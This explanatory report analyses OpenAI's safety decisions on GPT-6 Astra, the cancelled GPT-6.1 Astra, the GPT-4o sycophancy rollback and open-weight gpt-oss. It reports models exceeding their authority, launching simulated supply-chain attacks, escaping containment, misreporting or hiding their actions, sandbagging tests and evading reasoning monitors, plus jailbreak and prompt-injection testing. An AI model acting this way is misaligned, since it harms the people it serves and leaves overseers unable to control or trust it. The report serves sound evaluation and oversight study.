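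In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Much of it dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest published. OpenAI used that version's thresholds to approve Astra, so it made its first decision about a Critical model under rules it had already decided to replace.

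### The slowdown in August

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but the break-in showed that a model could cause harm before release and without a malicious user.

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. These included isolated test environments, limited network access, encryption of the model and monitoring of every task in which Astra used tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing its own model because of hacking risks.

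OpenAI acted before it was certain that the model needed stronger protection, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4. It paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

The internal monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. That is soon enough to interrupt an attack that takes half a day, but too late to stop an agent from deleting a database, which can take seconds.

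### Evidence for the Critical level

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. The evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. OpenAI didn't rely heavily on this score, because Astra's training data may have included descriptions of the flaws. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it.

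OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The most direct evidence came from tests on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but weren't allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

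The security company Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Astra didn't break any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's laboratory tests covered only one browser and one operating system, so the classification was partly a judgement. OpenAI chose the stricter classification, which delayed the product, although a reputation for powerful models also helps a company commercially.

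### Attacks on Astra's safeguards

OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user could get it to attack something, or it could do so without being asked. The worst cases OpenAI planned for included self-spreading attacks on widely used software, disruption of power or water systems, and a break-in costing billions of dollars at international financial institutions.

To test for the first danger, OpenAI reran jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models. None of the previously reported hacking jailbreaks produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, and neither did systematic variations on them. But a new automated search found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and was still testing those protections against modified attacks when it published the results.

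Part of this search used as much computing as one A100, an older Nvidia chip, could do in 200,000 hours, or about 23 years. The attackers could also read Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal rules, which outsiders can't.

Four outside companies also attacked the system and could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. OpenAI counted a jailbreak only if it got forbidden help and left the model capable enough to be useful. None of the companies found one, but OpenAI doesn't report how long they worked, so readers can't compare this result with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

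Without its outer safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests in a fixed set of jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 94.7% to 98.3% of requests in the biology and violence sets. Its own refusals were therefore weakest in hacking, where its abilities were most dangerous, which makes the classifiers around the model especially important there.

OpenAI also trained a stricter refusal mode for accounts it considers risky. In this mode, Astra refuses most requests that could help either attackers or defenders, even though ordinary users are allowed to make them. OpenAI can also restrict the account further, suspend it or invite the user to apply for vetted access.

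Moving suspicious accounts to a stricter mode lets OpenAI keep the model useful for most people while responding to patterns such as repeated attempts to link exploits together. But it works only after an account has attracted attention, so an attacker who splits a project among several new accounts may avoid the stricter mode altogether. OpenAI includes this tactic in its threat model and acknowledges that account restrictions are coarse and will sometimes catch legitimate researchers.

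### Monitoring that can stop a task

Astra writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before and during a task. A monitoring system checks this text and Astra's actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. If the system detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the task. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, the user may be able to review what happened and let the task continue.

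The monitor runs alongside Astra and doesn't approve each action beforehand, so harm can occur before it reacts. Its coverage also depends on how a customer connects to the model. Some requests through OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for developers, carry nothing that links them into one conversation. The monitor can raise an alert about those requests but can't pause the work.

Astra is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which is a more fundamental difficulty. Researchers gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

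OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that tried to underperform in secret. This matters for release decisions because OpenAI rated Astra below Critical in biology partly based on its test scores. There is no evidence that Astra held back on those tests, but the monitoring can't rule it out.

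Monitors did much better when they could see actions as well as reasoning. In one set of tests, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage the company's systems while doing an ordinary coding task. A specialised monitor with the full record caught almost all of the sabotage. The monitor that OpenAI actually uses less reliably gave such cases the top priority, which alerts the security team immediately. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the long reasoning needed for complicated tasks.

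OpenAI disclosed this weakness on the day of release, in *Safety overview* (2026). It said it released Astra anyway because most of the evasion happened when testers asked for it, and because Astra broke rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's tests. In one test, though, Astra evaded monitoring without being asked to. When researchers told it to attack a forbidden target, mentioning that a monitor would read its reasoning made it write less, and the monitor caught fewer attacks.

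The company says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit unless it has new evidence that its models behave well, but it hasn't said what the limit is. If it published a figure, the promise would become a release criterion that outsiders could check.

### Access in stages

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to get access within days. OpenAI restricted advanced hacking work for longer, offering it first to a small group of testers and planning to extend access through a scheme called Daybreak Blue.

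To get access, organisations apply to the scheme, and individuals verify their identity and turn on extra account security. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed two kinds of professional security work with and without this access.

| Work requested | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test a system's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

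The large difference comes from the safeguards, because standard users have access to the same Astra model. The low figures are for tests of defensive work, so they don't measure how much an attacker could get with a jailbreak.

Under Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced hacking. OpenAI cites this as evidence that the scheme still blocks work outside its purpose. Anthropic has a similar arrangement with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but OpenAI sells the restricted and unrestricted versions under one name.

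### Simulated supply-chain attacks

Outside testers found signs of the second danger, that Astra might exceed its instructions and attack something. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on people who maintain open-source software. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that others will later install. Astra also created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission but continued without getting a person's approval.

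In July, agents in one of the institute's hacking exercises had already gone beyond the simulated networks and onto the live internet. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 events and another developer's models for the rest. According to CyberScoop, the institute accepted that its own choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, but was still surprised by its severity.

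OpenAI put the findings about Astra in the system card but left them out of the launch announcement. Socket criticized this omission, and although it has a commercial interest because it sells protection against supply-chain attacks, its complaint is fair.

Astra's simulated attacks are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that it is the company's best-behaved model. In one OpenAI test, researchers planted a forbidden shortcut near a very hard hacking problem. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test covered only two planted services. Astra may have learned to leave suspicious shortcuts alone without learning to stay within its assignment everywhere.

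The simulated attacks don't show how often the released product would attack anyone. The UK institute normally switches off developers' cyber classifiers in hacking tests, and CyberScoop quotes it as saying that these conditions don't reflect public access. In the public product, the classifiers are on, ordinary users rarely ask for anything like a hacking exercise, and the monitor may stop an attack partway through.

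The findings matter more for Daybreak Blue customers, who give Astra real hacking tasks under looser safeguards. To estimate the risk in that work, testers would need to run the same tests with the customers' exact settings.

### Containment or a smaller group of users

Restricting access greatly reduces the number of people who can easily use Astra to write exploits. OpenAI knows who has access, can monitor what they do with it and can revoke it. Defenders also get time to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. This is much better than giving everyone the same access when nobody knows how to eliminate a weakness.

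The advantage may not last long. GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and Axios concluded that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected. OpenAI can restrict only its own models, so the value of the delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix before another company releases a comparable model.

The restriction also leaves the dangerous ability in the public product. A jailbreak could give a standard user some of what Daybreak Blue offers, and someone could steal a vetted customer's account. OpenAI plans for stolen accounts, which is presumably why it requires the extra account security.

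Vetting can't stop prompt injection, because the attacker is someone other than the vetted user. Security researchers often have agents read strangers' code, which may contain hidden instructions. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on and estimated that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a hijacked agent with Daybreak Blue access could do more damage than one without it.

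Restricted access is therefore a good reason to accept the risk of misuse for a limited time, provided that the classifiers keep working and OpenAI keeps testing them. It protects poorly against a model that exceeds its instructions, because an honest user can trigger that behaviour by accident. OpenAI has to rely on Astra's training and the monitor to guard against this, and it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

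## GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra, two opposite decisions on bad behaviour

A model can mislead its user or exceed its instructions without anyone attacking it. OpenAI made opposite release decisions about two models with such faults. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, with a version that flattered users, and withdrew that version within days. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra.

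### Why GPT-4o began to flatter people

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the result as sycophancy, or behaviour aimed too much at pleasing users. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had given dangerous encouragement to one in 10,000 of them, 50,000 people would have received it in a week.

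The fault came from the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and the model learns to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

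A small change in the weights can be enough. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The main signal gives honest criticism 8 points and praise 6, while the signal from users gives them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, criticism wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 60%, praise wins by 7.2 to 6.8. (These numbers are invented.)

OpenAI had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. The harm appeared only when the changes were combined, so the checks on the finished model were the last chance to catch it.

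### What the checks covered

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, usage | Users seemed to like it |
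| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model. A basic test would have been easy to run. Testers could have shown the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a rival's, and checked whether its verdict changed. D'Amour and colleagues had used stress tests of this form in 2020.

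The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used to train the model. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. Averages also hide harm to small groups. If a thousand people enjoy the compliments and one stops taking necessary medicine, the trial will look like a success.

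OpenAI then trusted the good numbers over the testers' unease, which it later called "the wrong call". The decision was easier to defend at the time, because the testers hadn't named sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. A company would release very little if it stopped every release that someone found slightly off. But OpenAI could have treated the unease as a reason to run another test. It could have started by asking the testers for the conversations that had bothered them, since a feeling can't be reproduced or graded.

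By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI said could block a launch

Before the update, the OpenAI safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination (confidently stating false things) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a release.

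Afterwards, OpenAI said it would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or expert judgement, even when user trials looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an opt-in early-testing phase for users, and promised to explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

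The commitment to act on expert judgement corrects the mistake OpenAI made in April 2025, but OpenAI didn't say how worried its experts would have to be to stop a launch. A numerical threshold would be hard to set, but OpenAI could have named a person with the authority to stop a launch over the experts' concerns, or required a written answer to each concern before release.

### Safeguards in long conversations

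In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might direct a person to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many more messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. This is a stress failure, since the person may be in distress and isn't trying to bypass the safeguards.

Long conversations are risky even if the safeguards don't weaken. If every reply independently has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with 200 replies has about an 18% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If the safeguards do weaken, later replies are also more likely to be unsafe than earlier ones. To check for weakening, testers can send the same worrying message just before the fifth reply and just before the two-hundredth, then compare the failure rates. Ending or restarting long conversations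 might help if the later rate is higher, but if the rates are the same, the developer needs a model that is safer in general.

Some dangers become clear only over several messages, so a test of single messages would miss them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message revealed what the user intended. It also ran these conversations with a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from different conversations. Astra did significantly better than earlier models on all of these tests.

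### What is known about GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, after The Wall Street Journal reported the decision. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation or for reporting its work to users. Jain added that it was less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult.

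Other details come from the Journal's report. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites it as saying that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe.

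Jain's phrase about how the model "communicates back to the user" is milder than "deceptive". An agent that accidentally leaves out a skipped step can write exactly the same message as one that hides it. To call it deception, testers need some evidence that the omission was deliberate, for example from the model's written reasoning.

Jain's statement included no scores or thresholds. "Didn't quite" suggests a narrow failure, but outsiders can't tell how narrow, or whether OpenAI had set the passing score before it saw the results.

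The two faults are worse together. If an agent deletes a folder it shouldn't have touched and doesn't admit it, the owner may find out only after the backup that could have restored it has expired. OpenAI had published examples of such concealment twelve days earlier, in six reports on its models' behaviour during training and testing. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, one model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Another put research data on the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. OpenAI cautioned that these individual cases didn't show how often such things happen.

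### Tests of scope and honesty

In a scope test, testers give an agent a task, tell it what it may use, and add an obstacle that makes breaking those limits the easiest or only way to finish. For example, an agent might be asked to update the prices in an online shop with a password that works only for the price list. The update fails, and a file within reach contains the administrator's password. The agent passes if it stops and reports the problem, and fails if it uses the administrator's password, even if the prices end up correct. Testers score the test from a log of the agent's actions because the agent's own report may be wrong.

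An agent that gave up at every obstacle would get a perfect score. Testers also need tasks that have a permitted way around the obstacle, to see how often the agent finds it. Jain described the same trade-off between staying in scope and avoiding laziness. Rewarding persistence may teach a model to exceed its limits, while punishing every overstep may make it ask permission for routine steps such as opening a file.

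A model that stays within its authority in one test may not do so in another. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, a Russian-language report on the September launch, describes an OpenAI test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authority, even without its usual safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases. Yet Astra attempted unrequested supply-chain attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to identify which tests it had built after training the model, and to warn that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The timing of a test matters because training a model on one kind of trap may only teach it to avoid that trap.

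Honesty tests compare the agent's final message with the log. A grader lists what the agent did and what went wrong, then checks whether the message mentions the important parts. The agent can fail by claiming work it didn't do or by leaving out an action or obstacle, for example by saying that all its checks passed when three never ran. By October, OpenAI was reporting such tests separately. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and avoiding deception, including deception about obstacles.

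### Replaying ordinary work

Scope tests use planted temptations, so they don't show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary work. OpenAI's simulated deployment, which replays real past tasks with the new model, is better suited to estimating that.

OpenAI replayed 54,000 coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, which is too few to rule out rare behaviours. If the tasks were independent and none showed a particular behaviour, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate at about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a product that handled a million similar tasks a day could still produce more than 50 cases.

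Simulated deployment would have had a good chance of catching the GPT-4o problem. The sycophancy appeared in everyday conversations and was common enough for OpenAI to notice within two days. Replaying recent chats with the old and new versions would have let OpenAI compare their answers to the same users. Someone would still have had to look for flattery, or an automated audit would have had to flag it as a new pattern.

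### Checking whether the model recognises a test

Both kinds of test can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. One way to check is to read its chain of thought. OpenAI counts cases of "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It uses "oversight gaming" for the more serious cases, in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the result. A model that writes "this looks like a test" and then does the task normally has shown only verbalized metagaming.

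The count misses any recognition of the test that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A low count for a model like this is therefore weak evidence that it didn't recognise the test, though a high count is still a clear warning.

Hsu and Arnesen compared tests with real use, which avoids having to trust the model's written reasoning. But a developer can make this comparison for an unreleased model only if its own staff are already using it. Staff may use the model differently from the public, and a model that exceeds its instructions can do damage inside a company too.

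### Safety review from training to release

Partly for this reason, OpenAI starts its reviews well before public release. The company said in November 2026 that it assesses both the model and the safeguards during research, internal deployment and external deployment, and that a model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment because it doesn't yet count on the model to behave well. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access, on isolated machines with restricted privileges. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape the security boundaries or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. If the new model is more capable than the ones testing the containment, their failure to breach it will be less reassuring.

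During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, and OpenAI monitors every use that involves tools. OpenAI restricted the use of GPT-6 Astra at first, then let more staff write code with it. After external release, the model can work on customers' own computers, where OpenAI controls much less of the environment, so the model's behaviour and the product's limits matter more.

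An incident on 20 September shows why OpenAI doesn't rely on containment alone. According to Mint, an agent in training exploited a weakness in how its network handled internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the model wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions at each stage and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording does not specify which decisions these bodies see.

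By November OpenAI had also made safety cases part of its process. These are structured arguments that safety-critical industries have historically used (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A safety case for a coding agent might claim that the agent stays within its permissions in ordinary programming work. The developer would support this with scope tests, replayed tasks and monitoring records, and would state the assumptions behind that evidence, for example that the agent's good behaviour wasn't a result of recognising the tests.

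A safety case can expose a missing test for an important fault, while a list of test results can look complete without it. A safety case for the GPT-4o update would have required OpenAI to support a claim such as "the model tells people when they are wrong", for which OpenAI had no test to cite. But the developer usually writes the claims, and in April 2025 OpenAI might have left that one out, since its release checks did not include a sycophancy test either. Outside reviewers can help by proposing additional claims.

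### GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later

After the cancellation, OpenAI planned to look for the root cause of the problems and train the model further, rewarding correct behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would keep the same base model, the version before later training, for future GPT-6 models. This suggests that OpenAI blamed the later training, which had also caused the trouble with GPT-4o.

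OpenAI didn't hold back the whole GPT-6.1 series. It published safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions the prices of GPT-6.1 Sol. The September decision therefore depended on the results for one model.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated the 17th, seven weeks after the cancellation, and thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

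Reporting to the user was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one part of that area, so OpenAI can't have required the new model to do at least as well as the last release on every test. GPT-6.2 Astra may be a great improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra, but these findings compare it with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether OpenAI fixed the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

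OpenAI did expand its monitoring of the new models for unauthorised behaviour, strengthen containment during training, and limit GPT-6.2 Astra's most permissive hacking settings to a smaller approved group. It also made both models refuse more high-risk requests after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well. Monitoring might catch an agent that exceeds its instructions, but it is less useful against an incomplete report unless someone checks the report against the log.

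The omissions matter more because GPT-6.1 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning that it could help significantly with AI research. One danger OpenAI describes at this level is that a model could give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, which might then weaken the safety measures for later models. An agent could cause this harm unintentionally by leaving out an obstacle. If it fails to mention that a safety test didn't run properly, the researchers may trust a meaningless result.

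thezvi argues that similar alignment scores indicate a loss of ground, because the tests become more misleading over time as the challenge grows. The blogger also suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did badly on purpose in some biology tests. OpenAI's tests for the High level showed slightly lower scores, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. The two sets of tests may simply measure different skills, so this is a reason to investigate and falls well short of proof. The argument about alignment scores is stronger, since a model that recognises more tests can keep the same score while its ordinary behaviour gets worse.

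### A better rule or a more visible failure

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's rules had improved by September 2026. In early 2025 it used its deception tests mostly to track progress. After the GPT-4o episode it promised to let deception and unreliability block a launch, and seventeen months later it cancelled a model for much the same reasons. The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI, because customers would have valued a model more persistent than its predecessors, and the news came a day before the company's annual developer conference.

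The failure was also much harder to ignore. Testers can check a log to see whether an agent used a forbidden password, but not to find the point at which encouragement becomes flattery. By late September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and several other organisations, and Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. Releasing another model known to exceed its instructions would have been reckless even under the old rules.

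The hardest part of the 2025 promise was blocking a launch even when users like the model. GPT-6.1 Astra was only a partial test of this. Customers might have enjoyed its persistence, but few would knowingly want an agent that acts without permission and misreports what it did, so OpenAI's commercial interests mostly aligned with its safety rules. With GPT-4o, users liked the fault itself. A clearer test would be a model that does very well in user trials while a few experts say something is wrong.

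OpenAI has probably adopted a better process, but it is much less certain that it has a better rule. It could show that its rule is better by publishing the scores of GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same scope and honesty tests, along with the threshold that one model passed and the other failed.

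## gpt-oss, a model that cannot be recalled or patched

When an update made GPT-4o flatter people, OpenAI restored the old version in about a day. It can't do the same with gpt-oss, a pair of language models it released on 5 August 2025, because anyone can download their weights, change them and run the result on their own computers. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI hadn't released an open model since GPT-2. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller one can run with 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have.

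### Flaws that stay in every copy

OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so it can add a classifier, suspend an account or withdraw a model. Whoever downloads gpt-oss makes those choices instead. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could train away the refusals, and that OpenAI couldn't then add safeguards or revoke access. The company later published gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier, but people who run gpt-oss can leave it off.

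If OpenAI corrects a flaw in gpt-oss, it can publish a new version, but some users will never install it and an attacker will keep the old one. The fix and the retest therefore apply only to the new version, and the flaw remains in every downloaded copy of the old one. OpenAI accepted this when it released the weights, even for flaws that nobody had found yet.

A flaw that nobody can repair has longer to do harm. If a flaw leads to an average of one serious incident a month, we would expect about 0.3 incidents if the developer repairs it in ten days, but 36 if people use flawed copies for three years. Anthropic's jailbreak scale lets reviewers raise a finding's level when the developer can't apply a fix soon, which is always true of downloaded copies.

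Jailbreaks matter less for gpt-oss, because an attacker who can remove the model's refusals doesn't need to trick it. The risk then depends mainly on what the model can do without refusals, so a critical flaw and a dangerous level of ability are mostly the same thing. gpt-oss resisted known jailbreaks about as well as OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. That result helps predict what ordinary users will encounter, but it is almost useless for predicting what a determined attacker could do.

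OpenAI also knew of a more ordinary weakness when it released gpt-oss. In one test, users tried to override the instructions of the business running the model. The larger gpt-oss model followed the business's instructions in 78% of cases, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI didn't know why, but pointed out that businesses can train their own copies to resist jailbreaks better. This is reasonable advice, but not much use to a company without machine-learning engineers.

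### Two delays

OpenAI had planned to release the model by the end of June 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the first delay to unexpected research progress. In July, a week before the new date, he postponed the release again, this time for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

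The second delay lasted less than four weeks. Anthropic could release Claude Fable 5 while testers were still attacking it, because it could monitor users and repair the safeguards later. OpenAI had to finish checking gpt-oss before release, so testing time mattered much more.

### Training the model towards harm

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to build the model that a determined attacker would make from an open release. They called the method malicious fine-tuning, where fine-tuning means further training of a finished model, usually on a narrower range of tasks. Developers of open models had usually estimated the danger by counting how often the released version refused harmful requests, but the team objected that a determined attacker wouldn't use that version unmodified.

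OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible at biology, with access to web search, and another at hacking. They kept both versions private.

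The main closed model for comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High level in both fields. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The open models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. The table shows how the biology version of gpt-oss performed.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the other open models | Compared with human experts |
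| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | About the same | Better |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 | Better than most individuals, worse than their consensus |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek | Worse |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better | Worse |

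The model did well on questions about biology but less well on working out why an experiment had failed. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests, in which the modified model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek.

Extra training helped much less in hacking. On professional-level exercises, the modified model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from general faults, such as wasting time or stopping too early, rather than a lack of security knowledge. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model didn't reach High in either field.

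"Worst case" here means the worst that OpenAI could produce in the summer of 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that better ones might have made the model more capable. Attackers can combine an old copy of gpt-oss with any tool that appears later. If the model fails at hacking because it plans poorly, later planning software could make it more dangerous without any change to its weights. OpenAI could repeat the test every year, but it couldn't withdraw the model if the risk had grown.

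### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, 12 of which they labelled urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. It added training material on finding errors in lab procedures, built the test with unpublished procedures, and reported questions the model refused separately from those it couldn't answer. The separation matters because both get the same score.

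OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations:

- **Let the model try several times in every test and keep the best attempt.** OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little gain from the rest.
- **Drop the test on published lab procedures from the danger threshold, because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly.** OpenAI replied that the test gave a safety signal that no other test provided.
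- **Estimate how far an open model could fill the gaps left by a closed model's refusals.** OpenAI said its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the comparison would show little.

The second disagreement was important because much of the case for rating a model below High could depend on one biology test. According to METR (2025), o3 had already beaten the expert baselines in three of the four tests, all except the one on published procedures. METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI first described its decision as holistic, then said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them.

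METR's review improved the experiment, but METR had limited room to object. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

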